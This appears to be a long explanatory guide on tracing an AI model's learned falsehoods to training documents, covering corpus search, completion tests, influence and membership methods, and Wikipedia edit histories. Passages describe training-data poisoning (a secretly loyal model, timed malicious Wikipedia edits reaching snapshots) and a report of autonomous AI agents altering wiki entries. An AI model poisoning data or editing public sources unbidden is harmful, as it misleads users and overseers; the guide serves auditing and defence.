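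If the service finds the false claim, any developer that used that crawl could have collected it. The audited model's developer may have skipped the crawl or filtered out the page, and a model with a cutoff before the crawl must have learned the claim from an older copy or another page. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the claim was absent, since the service covers so little of the whole. Searches are case-sensitive, so "six bells" won't find "Six bells".

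A dated archive can narrow down when a claim first appeared. University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an index of 1.36 billion news articles that counts exact phrases by year. If a false story about a businessman first appears in the index the year after a model's training cutoff, the model probably didn't learn it from the press.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

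For closed models, an auditor can also run a completion test by giving the model the start of a suspected source and checking whether it continues with the same words. Snoswell and colleagues used completion tests to investigate how "vegetative electron microscopy" got into language models.

The phrase began when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns in two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. It reappeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues suspect that it was a mistranslation of the Farsi for "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique.

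In November 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the odd wording in another paper and posted a comment on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published research. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched Google Scholar, found more papers with the phrase and suggested that it came from a badly scanned article from 1959. He also suspected that an AI model had learned the phrase and passed it on to later papers. That can't easily explain why the phrase is in the 2017 paper, which appeared three years before GPT-3.

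Springer Nature retracted the paper the chemist had noticed. When the phrase appeared in a paper in one of Elsevier's journals, Elsevier at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

In the completion tests, GPT-3 continued extracts from the 1950s papers with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error.

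Some links in this chain are better supported than others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning joined words from two columns | The printed pages and their scanned text | Documented |
| A mistranslation put the phrase into the Iranian papers | The two Farsi words differ by one dot | Inferred |
| The phrase spread to other papers | 22 papers in Google Scholar | Documented |
| GPT-3 produced the phrase; GPT-2 and BERT did not | Completion tests | Documented |
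| The models first learned it through Common Crawl | A comparison of what was public about their data | Inferred |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reproduced it | Tests of both models | Documented, but not where they learned it |

Snoswell and colleagues' inference that the phrase came from Common Crawl is reasonable but uncertain. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more of their training text. GPT-2 might therefore have failed the test even if its training text had contained the phrase. The tests also can't fully distinguish the influence of the scanned papers from that of the Iranian ones, since GPT-3's training text could have included both.

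Searching C4 for the phrase might strengthen the case. C4 is an open corpus made from Common Crawl text collected in 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, and Infini-gram has an index of it. If the phrase is in C4, it was in Common Crawl early enough for GPT-3 to learn it. Crawls from 2025 would be less useful, because they may contain news reports about the mistake.

The completion tests began with a known error. A chemist had spotted the phrase by chance, and Magazinov had proposed where it came from, before Snoswell and colleagues reported their tests, so the team knew which words to look for and which papers to use as prompts. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week, now flags the phrase too, but it can only detect warning signs that someone has already identified. An auditor who doesn't yet know that the model is wrong about Marrowby's bells has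 no known error to start from.

### Using a completion test on a suspected page

Once an auditor suspects a page, a completion test can show whether the model has memorised it. The auditor might enter the page's opening paragraph up to the mention of the bells and see whether the model continues with "six bells, cast in 1784 by Tobias Crane". If Crane is an invention found only on that page, his name is much better evidence of memorisation than the number six, which the model could have guessed.

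Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that the standard test for memorisation gives a model the first part of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Both parts are usually 50 tokens long, which is about the shortest output that researchers accept as evidence. Also counting nearly exact continuations reveals considerably more memorised text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is much shorter than 50 tokens, but it still carries some weight because people so rarely write it independently.

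A model that fails the test may still have been trained on the page. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested models on 200 books from a common training dataset and found that the amount memorised varied greatly by model and by book. Some models could reproduce an entire book almost word for word. A model could also learn that Marrowby has six bells without memorising the sentence that says so.

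The auditor needs a control here too, such as similar pages that first appeared after the training cutoff and so can't have been in the training data. If the model continues those just as well, it is probably predicting the text from its style and subject. The test works best on a base model, since a chat model may comment on the passage instead of continuing it.

### What developers could keep and publish

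A developer could spare auditors much of this guesswork by keeping the training text. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that AI companies track all the data that goes into a model, using records that nobody can secretly alter. They could then filter out poisoned data before training, save the data for audits afterwards, or both. The author, who calls the piece a rough research note, suspects that leading companies audit only the finished model.

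Forethought mainly worries about an attacker making a powerful model secretly loyal to one person, which is much more serious than a wrong number of bells, but the same records would help with both. They would be most useful for tracing a false fact if they included each page's web address and collection date, any reworded version, and how often the page was used in training. Tamper-proof records matter less for accidental errors, since nobody is trying to hide those, but an auditor can't know in advance whether a search will find an accidental error or a deliberate one.

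Developers differ widely in what they publish. Snoswell and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI and many others refused to give precise details of their training data, and that copyright takedowns had hampered attempts to reconstruct some of the datasets. Many companies release a model's weights but not its training text, and Willison points out that outsiders then cannot audit that text.

Ai2 publishes the datasets from every stage of Olmo 3's training, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the base model's data as released and documented. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus also have public training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes two more models, each with 7 billion weights, released with their filtered training text. All of these projects are much smaller than those behind the leading commercial models, so an auditor can't assume that results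 from them apply to the commercial models.

In September 2026 Ai2 reported that an outside company, Goodfire, had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. In November 2026 Ai2 also released copies of Olmicro, a set of five small models, saved at different points in training. With copies like these and a record of the order of the training data, an auditor could find roughly when a model began to answer "six" and search the text it had been trained on just before then.

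A developer that won't publish its corpus could still search it for auditors. OLMoTrace's core software is public and works for any model whose operator has the full training data. Showing whole documents could expose copyrighted text or personal information, but the developer could return only the number of matches and each matching page's address and date. For Marrowby, those details would be enough to lead the auditor to the old encyclopedia page and its history.

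## Ranking the documents a claim probably came from

The search for "Marrowby AND six bells" returned nine documents, which an auditor can read in an hour. A search for a food supplement or a minor politician might return 40,000, most of which mention the subject without making the claim. The auditor then needs a method that puts the most likely sources at the top of the list, because few people will read much beyond the first ten.

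Some ranking methods check whether a document contains the claim (support). Others estimate whether the model would have answered differently if it had trained without the document (influence). Membership tests estimate only whether the document was in the training corpus.

A document can pass one of these tests and fail another. A list of two hundred neighbouring towers, most of them with six bells, could push a model towards "six" without mentioning Marrowby. A walking guide that praises the Marrowby pub could be in the corpus without affecting the answer about bells. The parish website supports the answer but went online too late to have influenced it. OLMoTrace orders documents by the words they share with the question and answer, so it is closest to a test of support.

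### Which document supports the claim

Researchers can score a ranking method only if they already know the right source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They continued training nine open chat models, each with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, on these articles. They kept five short questions about each article out of the training text and used them to test the models.

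FakeWiki also contains altered versions of the articles. Some are paraphrases, which keep the facts and count as correct sources. Others are "anti-documents", which keep the subject, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that matches only the topic will rank an anti-document as highly as the real source. Auditors face the same problem with different versions of a web page. The Marrowby page that lists six bells and the corrected page that lists eight may differ by one word.

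The main measure is Recall@10:

Recall@10 = (answers with at least one correct source in the top ten) / (all answers tested)

Li and colleagues asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms. The table gives Recall@10 in percent, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
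| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The text-search column reports the best of eleven methods for each model and form of question. This favors text search, because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method to pick. But the eleven don't include BM25, the standard keyword search, which has beaten more elaborate methods on other benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show that an auditor should replace keyword search with a trained ranker.

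#### How the ranker learns

The ranker turns each answer and each document into a list of numbers, and scores a pair by how closely the two lists match. It learns which numbers to assign through contrastive training. At each step it receives an answer, the true source and several wrong documents, and training adjusts it so that the true source scores higher than the others. The wrong documents include unrelated articles, similar articles found by text search, and anti-documents. Training reduces this quantity:

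loss = −ln [ e^(*s⁺*) / (e^(*s⁺*) + Σ e^(*s⁻*)) ]

Here *s⁺* is the score of the true source, and the sum covers the scores *s⁻* of the wrong documents. If the source scores 2 and two wrong documents score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the source's score to 4 cuts the loss to 0.07. An anti-document that scores almost as high as the source keeps the loss large, so the ranker improves by learning the details that distinguish the two.

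This training needs hundreds or thousands of answers whose sources the auditor already knows. The ranker also uses the audited model's internal activity, which an outsider with only chat access can't see. Li and colleagues tested a second method that needs no such training. This method, which combines text search with the model's internal activity, averaged 42.3%, only 2.0 points better than the stronger of the two alone.

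#### What a miss rate near half means

Averaged over all forms of question, the trained ranker put no correct source in its top ten for 47.8% of answers. At that rate, an auditor tracing 20 learned falsehoods would find a source for about ten.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that a false answer has a source in the collection, then reads the top ten documents and finds none. The chance that a source exists is still 32%:

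(0.5 × 0.478) / (0.5 × 0.478 + 0.5) ≈ 0.32

Auditors mostly ask plain questions, for which the miss rate is 22.8% and the remaining chance is 19%. Real audits will probably do worse, because FakeWiki has only a few thousand articles and a web corpus has billions of documents. Failing to find a source in the top ten results is only weak evidence that the model invented the claim, and is a reason to try other wordings or read further down the list.

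### Which document changed the answer

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for every document would take one training run per document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single finished model:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *z* is a training document, and *q* is the question together with the model's answer.
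- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a square table of curvature. It records how each number in the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
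- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up, after *H*⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.

In this form of the equation, a positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely.

In a model with only two weights, the gradient might be (2, −1) for the answer "six", (1, −1) for a page with six bells, and (−1, 1) for a page with eight bells. Without curvature, the first page scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3 and the second scores −3. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, *H*⁻¹ divides the first product by 4, because the same push moves a weight less where the loss curves steeply. The scores become 1.5 and −1.5.

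#### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries. Practical methods therefore shrink each gradient first, using a fixed set of random numbers to turn billions of entries into thousands while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. They then replace the curvature table with one built from the shortened gradients:

influence(*z*, *q*) ≈ *g_q*ᵀ (*G*ᵀ*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ *g_z*

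Here *g_q* and *g_z* are the shortened gradients, and *G* is a table with one row for each training document. *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and *λ* is a small positive number that keeps the inversion stable. The methods that need the least computation leave out the curvature and compare only the gradients.

The exact formula has problems too. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The paper also notes that the effect of removing one document can miss what a group of documents does together. If the corpus holds seven copies of the page with six bells, removing one leaves the other six, so each copy could have almost no influence by itself even if the seven together taught the model the number.

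#### Early results

To build their 2022 fact-tracing benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues found facts that a model didn't know and trained it on sentences stating them. To save computing time, they ranked only a small set of candidates that always included the true sources. BM25, a keyword search that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, beat the influence methods on the benchmark's real facts. Gradient methods were more competitive on invented facts, especially when the question and source used different wording.

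Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to saturation. Once a model predicts a fact confidently, the loss is low and the gradient nearly vanishes, which makes it hard to identify the documents the model learned the fact from. This is a problem for an auditor, who is looking for confident claims.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ranked all 365 million passages in the training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. Storing 65,536 numbers for each passage took 87 terabytes. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. To test whether a passage affected the model, they gave the finished model one more training step on that passage and measured the change in the answer's probability.

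| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding passages that affect the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer by 0.90 points, while sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52. These figures measure influence indirectly, because they come from one extra training step on a passage rather than from removing it from the original training.

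Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a California professor also named Alemayehu, so the model may have been guessing the city from the first name.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, the top ten included a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were true, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the answer key listed as a comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model guessed from incomplete information. TrackStar misses many supporting passages, so it may also have missed some false documents.

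#### Removing documents and training again

More recent experiments have checked such rankings by changing the corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They chose facts that a model had just learned, replaced related documents in the stretch of training data immediately before that point, and repeated the training on that stretch.

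Replacing the documents that named both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy, but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Suppressing the learning completely required replacing every document that named either one, which was 17.3–43.7% of the documents in that stretch. Earlier training may account for some of the facts that survived.

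For harder multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues also replaced the documents that search methods ranked highly. On MMLU questions that the larger model had learned, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8% when they replaced the documents BM25 ranked highly, and to 57.1% when they used a neural search method instead. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 26.9%. Accuracy fell further with BM25 in all six comparisons of this kind, but the documents it ranked highly never accounted for everything the model had learned.

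Text that mentions a subject without stating the fact seems to help a model answer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this in Persian. The model still got many facts right after the researchers removed sentences that named both the subject and the answer. Removing every sentence that named the subject cut one recall score from 30.1% to 24.4%, about the same as the English base model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference.

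Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch with and without the relevant sentences. Their Wikipedia model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the corpus had reasonable evidence, and it lost only 261 of those when they removed the sentences. For the facts that did depend on the removed text, they checked which sentences the influence methods ranked highest. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences named both the subject and the answer, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. With one method, 66% of the top sentences in Wikipedia named only one of the two.

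Some of the top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods rescale gradients so that long documents don't dominate, and this gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. An auditor could easily mistake such a fragment for a meaningful lead.

These models are tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, influential passages were more likely to state the fact, so the rankings may be more useful for larger models.

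#### Why repeated claims are hard to trace

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that most influence methods are worse at tracing a claim when many documents repeat it. They taught a model with 4 billion weights 50 invented facts, each about a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of documents per fact. They measured the share of a fact's *N* source documents that a method placed in its top *N*.

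A method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's wording but were about other functions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had unique names.

The trouble is that only a few words in each document carry the fact, while the usual score averages over all of them. A long page about Marrowby might have one sentence about bells, and the rest of the page would drown it out. Saturation makes this worse. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the usual gradient is:

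∇*L*(usual) = (1 − *p*) × ∇*L*(log-odds)

At *p* = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.01, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing. Yu and colleagues removed the multiplier by switching to the log-odds loss, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

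They also tested the new loss on the real facts from the 2022 benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, combining the new loss with scoring only the top ten tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The larger drops show that the improved rankings identified documents the model had relied on more heavily. The top-ten scoring helped much less here than on the invented facts, so an auditor shouldn't assume that ten is the right number.

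#### Influence methods on larger models

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) searched 3.8 million post-training examples for the sources of answers from Apertus, the largest model in these studies, with 70 billion weights. It saved space by storing each table of gradient numbers as two short lists whose products approximate the table. A table of 100 rows and 100 columns takes 200 numbers this way instead of 10,000. The most accurate version used about 1.4 terabytes and handled 1,000 answers in 14 minutes once the index was built.

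A language model rated the top-ranked example's relevance to each answer from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.9. The collection was also about a hundredth as large as the one Chang and colleagues searched. Li, Le and colleagues leave tests on full pre-training corpora to future work, though models learn most encyclopedia facts during pre-training.

If an auditor has both the corpus and the weights, I would start with a BM25 keyword search and reorder the results by influence score. BM25 takes little compute and is good at finding documents that contain the claim, and the influence scores can suggest which of those affected the model. The auditor can also subtract each document's influence on "eight bells" from its influence on "six bells", to cancel the effect of text that makes any sentence about Marrowby more likely. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, this subtraction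 helped with some points of grammar but barely changed the rankings for facts.

### Whether the document was in the corpus

An auditor who can't search the corpus may still want to know whether a suspected page was in it. Membership tests rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they trained on. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*wₜ* | earlier tokens) ]

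Here *n* is the number of tokens and *wₜ* is the token at position *t*. A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a page was in the training data, since a page full of stock phrases is easy to predict even if it wasn't.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing each document with others that were definitely not in the corpus:

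1. Split the document into passages and combine several measures, including perplexity, into one score per passage. The auditor sets the weight of each measure using documents known to be in or out of the corpus.
2. Give each passage a p-value, which is roughly the share of passages from outside the corpus that score at least as high.
3. Combine the *J* passages into a document score, *T* = (1/*J*) Σ cot(π*pⱼ*), where *pⱼ* is the p-value of passage *j*.
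4. Compare *T* with the scores of *n* other documents from outside the corpus. If *b* of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + *b*) / (*n* + 1).

The cotangent in the third step lets one passage with strong evidence raise a document's score a lot. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, and a p-value of 0.001 contributes 318. A document with one passage at 0.001 and seven at 0.5 scores about 40, whereas the plain average of its p-values is about 0.44, close to the 0.5 it would be without the unusual passage.

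#### Error control and access

With this procedure, an auditor who flags a document only when its p-value is at most 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of falsely flagging any given document from outside the corpus. For a whole collection, the auditor can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged documents, for example to 10%.

Both guarantees depend on the comparison documents resembling the suspected ones in topic, period and source. Pages written after the training cutoff are convenient, but they may mention newer events and use newer phrases, which makes them harder for the model to predict for reasons other than their absence from the training data. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set with unusually long medical answers, the share of false alarms rose above the 10% limit in one test.

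The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to each token in a text of their choice, which many chat services don't provide. Some of the measures require the model's probabilities for every possible next token. To test for data used in fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset), the auditor also needs access to the model from before fine-tuning.

#### Weaker signals from pre-training

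The table shows how many documents the method identified when the researchers knew which ones each model had trained on. The last column gives the share it identified when every document in the collection was in the training data and the limit on false alarms was 10%.

| Documents | Training stage | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Identified in a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
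| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 15.6% | 23.0% | 11–13% |
| Synthetic web-style text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% | Over 90% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that post-training data leaves stronger signals than pre-training data, perhaps because the model trains on it more times. The medical records fit that explanation well. The synthetic text fits less well, because the model trained on it ten times, yet at the strictest setting the method caught no more of it than of the papers. The three tests also used different models and kinds of text, so the training stage may not explain the whole difference.

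For a page from pre-training, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one, which barely changes the odds. Suppose the auditor starts with an even chance that the page was in the corpus. If the test flags it at the 1% setting, the chance rises to 94%; if not, it falls only to 46%. These figures come from long scientific papers split into eight passages of 1,024 tokens. Short pages, such as one about a village church, have less text to test, so the method would probably catch fewer of them.

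Testing many documents together is more sensitive. Niu and colleagues tested collections in which half of the papers were in the corpus. They detected a difference from the comparison papers in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. Such a test could help a publisher show that a developer used its archive, but it wouldn't identify the page that the claim about Marrowby's six bells came from.

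#### Why membership doesn't prove cause

Even if the auditor knows that a page saying the tower has six bells was in the corpus, the model may have learned the number from another page or guessed it from other village towers. Most documents have no noticeable effect on any particular answer. The auditor could show that the page mattered by retraining the model without it and getting a different answer, but usually only the developer can do that. An unchanged answer wouldn't rule the page out, because other copies of it could have supplied the number.

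Membership tests are also poor at telling versions of a page apart. If volunteers corrected "six" to "eight" and changed nothing else, the model would predict both versions about equally well, so a positive result could mean that the corpus contained the corrected page. The auditor needs the page's edit history to find out when the false number was on the page and whether a snapshot could have caught it.

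## Reading the edit history of a Wikipedia source

Wikipedia keeps every revision of its pages, with the date, the editor and any comment the editor left. So an auditor can usually read a page as it stood when a developer copied it, even if volunteers have corrected it since. For most other websites, the auditor depends on whichever copies an archive saved.

### Finding the version the model read

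The developer's documentation is the best guide to the snapshot date. Developers with open corpora often name the Wikipedia snapshot they used, and the snapshot file gives the number and time of each page's revision. For a closed model, the auditor may know only the training cutoff. The model can't have been trained on a revision saved after that date, but it may have been trained on a much older one, as the RedPajama models apparently were, so it makes sense to check the page at the cutoff and at several earlier dates.

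Suppose the history of the Marrowby page looks like this (the dates, like the village, are invented):

| Date | Edit | Bells after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2019 | A volunteer creates the page, citing the county register | Eight |
| 2 February 2024 | An unregistered editor changes one word and leaves no comment | Six |
| 23 February 2024 | A bell-ringer restores the old number | Eight |

The snapshot from 12 February 2024 contains the wrong number, "six", and the one from 1 March contains the right number. If the developer documented using the March snapshot, the model didn't learn "six" from that snapshot, though it could have learned it from a web crawl or from another site that copied the page in February. If the developer states only a cutoff of June 2024, either version could have been in the corpus.

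An old revision of a Wikipedia page may not show what readers saw at the time, because Wikipedia displays it with the current versions of its templates, the blocks of text and data that many pages share. If the number of bells comes from a template or from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts, the auditor also has to check the history of that template or Wikidata entry.

To find the edit that introduced a claim, the auditor can open a revision in the middle of the history, check whether it contains the claim, and repeat this in whichever half must contain the change. For a page with 200 revisions, this means opening about eight of them. But if editors removed and restored the claim several times, the search can end at a restoration instead of the original edit.

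### Tracing each word to an edit

*WikiWho* (Flöck and Acosta, 2014) describes an algorithm that assigns each word on a page to the revision in which it first appeared. It goes through the revisions in order and does the following for each:

1. Split the text into paragraphs, sentences and words.
2. Find paragraphs that match one in an earlier revision, and let their words keep the origins they already have.
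3. Do the same for sentences in the remaining paragraphs.
4. Compare the words that are left with the previous text, and credit the current revision with the new ones.

WikiWho compares each revision with older revisions as well as the previous one, so it can attribute restored text to the people who wrote it. If a vandal empties a page and a volunteer restores it, a comparison with only the empty version would attribute the whole text to the volunteer. WikiWho also records when each word was removed and restored, so an auditor can add up how long a claim was on the page.

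Flöck and Acosta tested the algorithm on 240 words from English Wikipedia whose origins people had traced by hand. It found the right origin for 95% of them on average, over 10% better than the best earlier method. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about three points either way. Errors are probably more common for a word like "six", which may occur several times on a page, than for a rare surname. The auditor should look up several words of the claim and then read the edit itself.

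Even a correct WikiWho result identifies only the edit that added the words to this page. If an editor merged an article about Marrowby's church into the one about the village, WikiWho would attribute the church text to the merge, and the auditor would have to search the church article's history for the original edit.

### What a snapshot catches

If a false edit stands for a time *t* and snapshots come at regular intervals of length *s*, the chance that at least one snapshot catches it is:

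P(caught) = *t*/*s*, or 1 if *t* is longer than *s*

With a snapshot every 15 days, an edit that lasts five minutes has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of appearing in one, and an edit that lasts six hours has a 1 in 60 chance. "Six bells" stayed in the Marrowby article for three weeks, so at least one snapshot would certainly include it. The formula assumes that the timing of the edit is independent of the timing of the snapshot, which is reasonable for pranks and honest mistakes.

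An attacker may edit a Wikipedia article to get false text copied into a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, without further precautions, malicious edits could have reached a snapshot in about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. They based this on past snapshots and reverts, and made no such edits themselves. The estimate measures how exposed Wikipedia was at the time, so an auditor can't use it to work out how much false text a snapshot contains.

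Carlini and colleagues proposed taking snapshots at less predictable times, or giving volunteers time to undo bad edits before the text enters a snapshot. Either would help against edits that last minutes or hours, but not against a false claim that nobody notices for a year.

Developers can now get Wikipedia's text in more ways. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, released a dataset of English and French articles on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The foundation also sells companies access to snapshots and a live feed of changes. A developer that uses the feed may have no single snapshot date, so an auditor would need to know when the developer last updated its copy of each page.

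### How long false articles last

The number of false statements on Wikipedia at any moment is roughly the number people add per day multiplied by how many days each lasts. If people add 1,000 a day and each lasts five minutes, three or four are live, but if they add ten a day and each lasts a year, 3,650 are. Most of the false statements in a snapshot will therefore be ones that volunteers are slow to find.

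Some hoaxes do last that long. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied articles written as hoaxes and found that volunteers caught about 90% within an hour, while about 1% survived for more than a year. So at most about 10% survived the first day, and at least about one in ten of those lasted more than a year. Out of 1,000 hoaxes, the 900 caught within an hour would spend at most 900 hours on the site in total, while the ten that lasted more than a year would spend at least 87,600.

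In *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) collected 311 hoax articles and compared them with real articles on similar subjects. The hoaxes were hard to tell from the real articles by style. Their median sentence had 22 words, against 21 in the real articles, and the reading level was almost the same. In the discussion about deleting one hoax, a volunteer wrote, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically".

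The edit histories differed more. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke could recover them for only 164 of the hoaxes, because Wikipedia had deleted some of the articles. They divided each history into four equal periods and looked for bursts of editing. Higher numbers in the table mean more bursts.

| Part of the article's life | Hoaxes | Real articles |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Second quarter | 0.02 | 0.17 |
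| Third quarter | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Last quarter | 0.75 | 0.42 |

After the initial checks on new pages, hardly anyone edited the hoaxes until the discussion about deleting them. In a test with 100 real articles for every hoax, a program given only the months in which people had edited each article found 69% of the hoaxes, and 97% of the articles it flagged were hoaxes.

An auditor can't expect that accuracy on a live page. The burst of edits at the end happens because somebody has found the hoax, so an undiscovered hoax won't show it yet. The program's input also included actual calendar months, so it may have partly learned which years the known hoaxes came from. The long quiet stretch in the middle is still useful evidence that few people have checked the text, but a true page about a village like Marrowby would have one too.

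#### Claims that acquire sources later

According to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, an anonymous prankster created a Wikipedia article in 2011 that named a university friend, Alan MacMasters, as the nineteenth-century inventor of the toaster. The article had dates of birth and death, a doctored photograph and a handful of citations, and it stayed up for more than a decade. At two snapshots a month, at least 240 copies of Wikipedia named the wrong inventor.

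A hoax that lasts this long can acquire sources it didn't have at the start. Someone adds a false statement without a citation, a journalist repeats it, and a later editor cites the journalist's article as its source. Input gives the example of a Berlin street that, according to Wikipedia, people called "Stalin's toilet". News outlets repeated the nickname until the journalist Andreas Kopietz confessed to inventing it. An article about a made-up Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens lasted about ten years, until 2015, and by then several published books had discussed the god.

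An auditor can use the edit history to detect circular sourcing, where Wikipedia cites an article that took its claim from Wikipedia. If the history shows that a sentence was added in 2011 and the article it cites was published in 2013, the editor can't have taken the sentence from that article. The journalist may have had a source other than Wikipedia, so the auditor should look for one in the article. If there isn't one, the article adds nothing to the evidence for the claim.

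An auditor tracing a learned falsehood still has to consider the copies. A model might have learned about MacMasters from a newspaper or a school website even if its developer excluded Wikipedia from the corpus. The edit history of the Wikipedia article would then show where the story began, but not which document the model learned it from.

### Errors that AI tools have added

Wikipedia's edit histories also contain text that language models wrote. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI tools. The association says it has published more than 1,500 articles. The volunteer editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found unsourced sentences and swapped sources. One draft about a French noble family cited a book page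 that doesn't mention the family. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material.

Wikipedia's editors then agreed that once any of the association's translators had received four warnings in six months for text not supported by the cited sources, they would block that translator if they found another example. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that errors do occur, but people review the translations and a second language model now checks them too.

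An auditor can handle these errors like any others, and can also compare the translation with the original article. A translation is usually added in a single large edit, whose comment should name the original. If the false claim isn't in the French page, it entered during translation.

Nobody has a good count of such errors. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) puts the effect of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1% in certain categories, but this figure doesn't measure whether the text is false. English Wikipedia now bans AI-generated articles, though the ban doesn't change the snapshots that developers already have. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) mentions unreliable citations among the problems volunteers face.

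The editor named in the history may not be a person. WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (October 2026) reported that Wikipedia's operator had found signs that autonomous OpenAI agents had changed wiki entries. The report doesn't establish that the changes were wrong.

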